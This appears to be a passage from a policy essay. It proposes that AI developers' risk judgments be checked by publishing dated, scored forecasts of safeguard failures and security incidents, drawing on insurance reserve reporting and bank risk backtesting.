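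METR's November work found a discrepancy with the public report, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them provides little evidence. A better test would follow the same subject as reviewers gain access. Suppose a developer had rated its risks too low because nobody could check the evidence. Once it knows that resident evaluators will see everything, it should raise those ratings in its next report by more than new events can explain. If the ratings don't change after access improves, and the evaluators agree with them, dependence and missing data were probably not causing much bias.

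But developers choose whom to admit, just as insurers choose their actuaries. Companies with the least to hide may be the first to grant access, which would make it look less useful than it is. Illinois's audits should help, because large developers won't be able to opt out.

Giving reviewers better access doesn't let other readers check their conclusions, as the redactions in METR's report on research speed showed. By contrast, readers who doubt an insurer's reserve can look up the insurer's past errors in Schedule P without trusting its actuary.

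### A substitute for Schedule P

Nobody can score a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, but researchers could score the developer's forecasts of related events that happen more often. A developer might state the probability that a model will reach a given test score by June, that outsiders will get past a particular safeguard within six months, or that the company will have a serious security incident this year. It would date each forecast, publish every revision and later report what happened.

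Six months of forecasts about safeguard failures could be a better test of a developer's judgment than a century without a catastrophe. Suppose a developer gives each of 40 safeguards a 10 percent chance of failing within six months. If the forecasts are right, about four should fail, and if the failures are also independent, the chance of nine or more is about 1.5 percent. Nine failures would therefore be strong evidence that the developer was too optimistic.

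The usual way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Clark's forecast, taken as exactly 60 percent, will score 0.16 if AI can do fully autonomous research by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it can't. We can't learn much about Clark's judgment from one forecast, and people may disagree about whether the event has happened.

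Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A developer that believes the chance is *p* but states *f* worsens its expected score by (*f* − *p*)². If it believes 30 percent and states 10 percent, it loses only 0.04. The penalty is quadratic in the bias, as in the simple model of biased reporting. If understating by *b* brings a gain of *kb*, and each point of score is worth *w* to the developer, it will understate by *k*/(2*w*). Publishing scores therefore reduces bias only to the extent that customers, investors or regulators care about them.

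Bank regulators raise a bank's capital requirement by up to a third if its losses exceed its estimates too often. Begley and colleagues still found that banks substantially under-report their risk, so a penalty that comes a year later doesn't remove the motive to do so.

A developer's forecast record also wouldn't show how well it judges the chance that an ordinary failure becomes a catastrophe. It could predict its security incidents perfectly and still misjudge whether one of them could kill thousands of people. A good record in calm years also may not last. From 2002 to 2006, banks' losses exceeded their value-at-risk estimates 0.09 times a quarter, well below the 0.63 that accurate estimates would produce. In the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, they did so 1.52 times a quarter.

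Developers could game the record by choosing easy questions, wording them vaguely, or adding many trivial forecasts to improve their average. They could also record fewer incidents by looking for them less carefully. Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators compare banks' estimates, each bank might report whatever it expects the others to report, and developers could copy each other's forecasts in the same way. The German evidence suggests that forecasts could also stay accurate on familiar tests but be optimistic for new models, where decisions depend on them.

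An outside body could prevent some of this by writing the questions, requiring every large developer to answer them, and publishing the answers, including those a company later regrets. Someone other than the developer would also need to decide what counts as an incident. Existing public data are a poor basis for that decision. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, logs news of a company's risk report as an incident or hazard. A count based on such entries would penalize developers for disclosing risks.

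Secrecy is easier to deal with. A developer could deposit confidential forecasts, like those Anthropic showed METR, with a third party on the day it makes them. The third party could publish them a year or two later, once competitors have little to learn from them. Insurers' Schedule P figures also take years to become informative, but they have supported decades of research.
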